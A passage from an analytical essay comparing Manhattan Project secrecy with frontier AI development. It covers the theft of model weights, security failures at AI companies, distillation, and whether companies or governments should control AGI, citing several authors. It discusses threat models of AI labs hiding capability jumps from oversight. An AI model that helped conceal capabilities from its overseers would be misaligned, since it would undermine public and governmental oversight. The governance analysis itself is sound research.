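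Ord concludes that rivals would stay just behind, but his nuclear evidence does not quite establish this. The Soviet Union took almost five years to test the implosion bomb its spies had described, because it still needed uranium, reactors and factories. Rival AI companies already own chips and data centers, so a leaked idea could help them within weeks. Leads in AI are therefore probably shorter than the American lead on the bomb, which makes Ord's conclusion more plausible than his nuclear evidence alone suggests.

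He also describes the feasibility of a bomb as a secret that mattered more than any design. He compares a government's decision to pursue one to an auction in which every bidder pays but only some receive anything, since a government that spent too little, or tried for something impossible, would lose its money. Hiroshima showed that a bomb was possible. *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* (2023) observes that it also led Stalin, who already knew about the American project, to commit far more resources to his own. An AI company might therefore hide a successful demonstration even when its rivals already suspect what it is doing. The analogy is weaker on feasibility itself, since the leaders of several AI companies have said publicly for years that they expect to build AGI.

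An AI company is most vulnerable to theft. A trained model consists of its *weights*, the numbers that training produces. They take up terabytes, but AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) notes that someone with unrestricted access could copy them easily. Soviet engineers still had to build everything their spies described, whereas a thief who copied a model's weights would have the finished system and need only enough chips to run it.

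AI Frontiers also gives reasons to doubt the companies' defenses. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and learned details of how its researchers designed models. In July 2025 a US government employee accidentally exposed access to at least 52 internal models at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The research institute RAND rates AI security on five levels, the highest meant to stop the most capable governments. Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as meeting the second-lowest.

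Stricter rules would be hard to impose. Groves could send scientists to a guarded town in New Mexico, but an AI engineer who disliked such conditions could join a competitor. Background checks would also be complicated, because by some measures almost half of the field's leading researchers came from China. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, says the strictest rules would need to cover only the small groups who work directly with the weights.

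Keeping a model internal protects it from one kind of copying, *distillation*, in which competitors train a smaller model to imitate the answers of a model they can query. A company may therefore have a security reason to delay a release, and outsiders would find it hard to tell that from a wish to hide a jump.

### Whose decision it would be

The historical programs are most misleading about who has the authority to decide. Roosevelt was an elected president with the legal power to build the bomb, and a few congressional leaders could have refused to fund the project. An AI company's executives answer to directors and investors, and nobody has elected them to make decisions for a country. If they hid an intelligence explosion, they might hide it even from the president.

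*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that the Manhattan Project's leaders gave avoiding political oversight at home a higher priority than stopping spies. An AI company afraid of a government takeover would have the same priority for a similar reason. Its own government could stop it, and a foreign one probably could not.

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how this kind of secrecy affected decisions after the war. Groves won arguments by telling opponents that they lacked the secret information to judge. Bush, Conant and Szilard thought the Soviet Union could build a bomb fairly quickly, but the project's rules kept them from making their case widely. Groves persuaded Truman that the American monopoly would last a long time, but it ended in 1949.

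Zaidi and Dafoe describe a January 1946 war plan that called for 196 atomic bombs, at a time when even the officers writing such plans did not know how many existed. The United States had about seven at the end of that year.

Zaidi and Dafoe's evidence concerns government, but it probably carries over well to AI companies. If only a few executives knew what a new system could do, they could dismiss critics in the same way, and they would be judging its dangers much as a few Los Alamos theorists judged the risk that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. But Zaidi and Dafoe also note that secrecy sometimes helps rivals cooperate, as when President Nixon's officials approached China privately before the public could object.

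Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Critics of the comparison say that nuclear weapons are physical objects that governments controlled from early on, while AI is software with uses across the economy, built mostly by private companies. Hatz answers that these differences can make the comparison useful, since they may show that a policy that worked for uranium is unsuitable for software. The literature contains more doubt about secrecy than enthusiasm for it. Hatz cites Ord, and Zaidi and Dafoe, as critics of secrecy, along with a study by Katja Grace that found Szilard's early secrecy campaign had limited or ambiguous success. All of them draw on the same few years of history, which cannot show how often secrecy does harm.

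Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, uses the same history to argue for a government project. In *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that the US government will take control of the most advanced AI work by 2027 or 2028, probably through contracts and a merger of the leading companies. He thinks no private company can protect its models from Chinese spies, and no chief executive should command what may become the most powerful military technology. He would also rather officials decide whether to delay a dangerous system than leave that decision to competing companies.

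His point about command is hard to dismiss, because a company's board is a weaker check than courts, elections and an army's habits of obedience to law. But nuclear weapons are an unusual case. Governments use electricity, jet engines and computers in their militaries without owning the industries that make them, and keep secret only the last few steps of adapting them for military use. If AI is more like electricity, the US government may never need to take over the companies. This objection is weaker for AI research, because an AI company already has the engineers, chips and data it needs to turn a model into better models.

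Aschenbrenner draws two lessons from the Manhattan Project that need correcting. He writes that Congress did not know about the project, and he suggests that the Senate confirm the leaders of the new AI project. Seven members of Congress did know, but that gave the rest no say in the decision. He also offers the Quebec Agreement as a model for an alliance of democracies, but because the agreement was secret, Congress was free to contradict it.

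A government project might be no more open than a company. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether the US government should run one, but proposes rules in case it does. Employees could report safety concerns through an advocate who kept their names secret, and the project would have to resolve each complaint. A board of technical experts would have legal power to block the training of a new model. Szilard had neither protection in 1945, when his petition had to pass through Groves.
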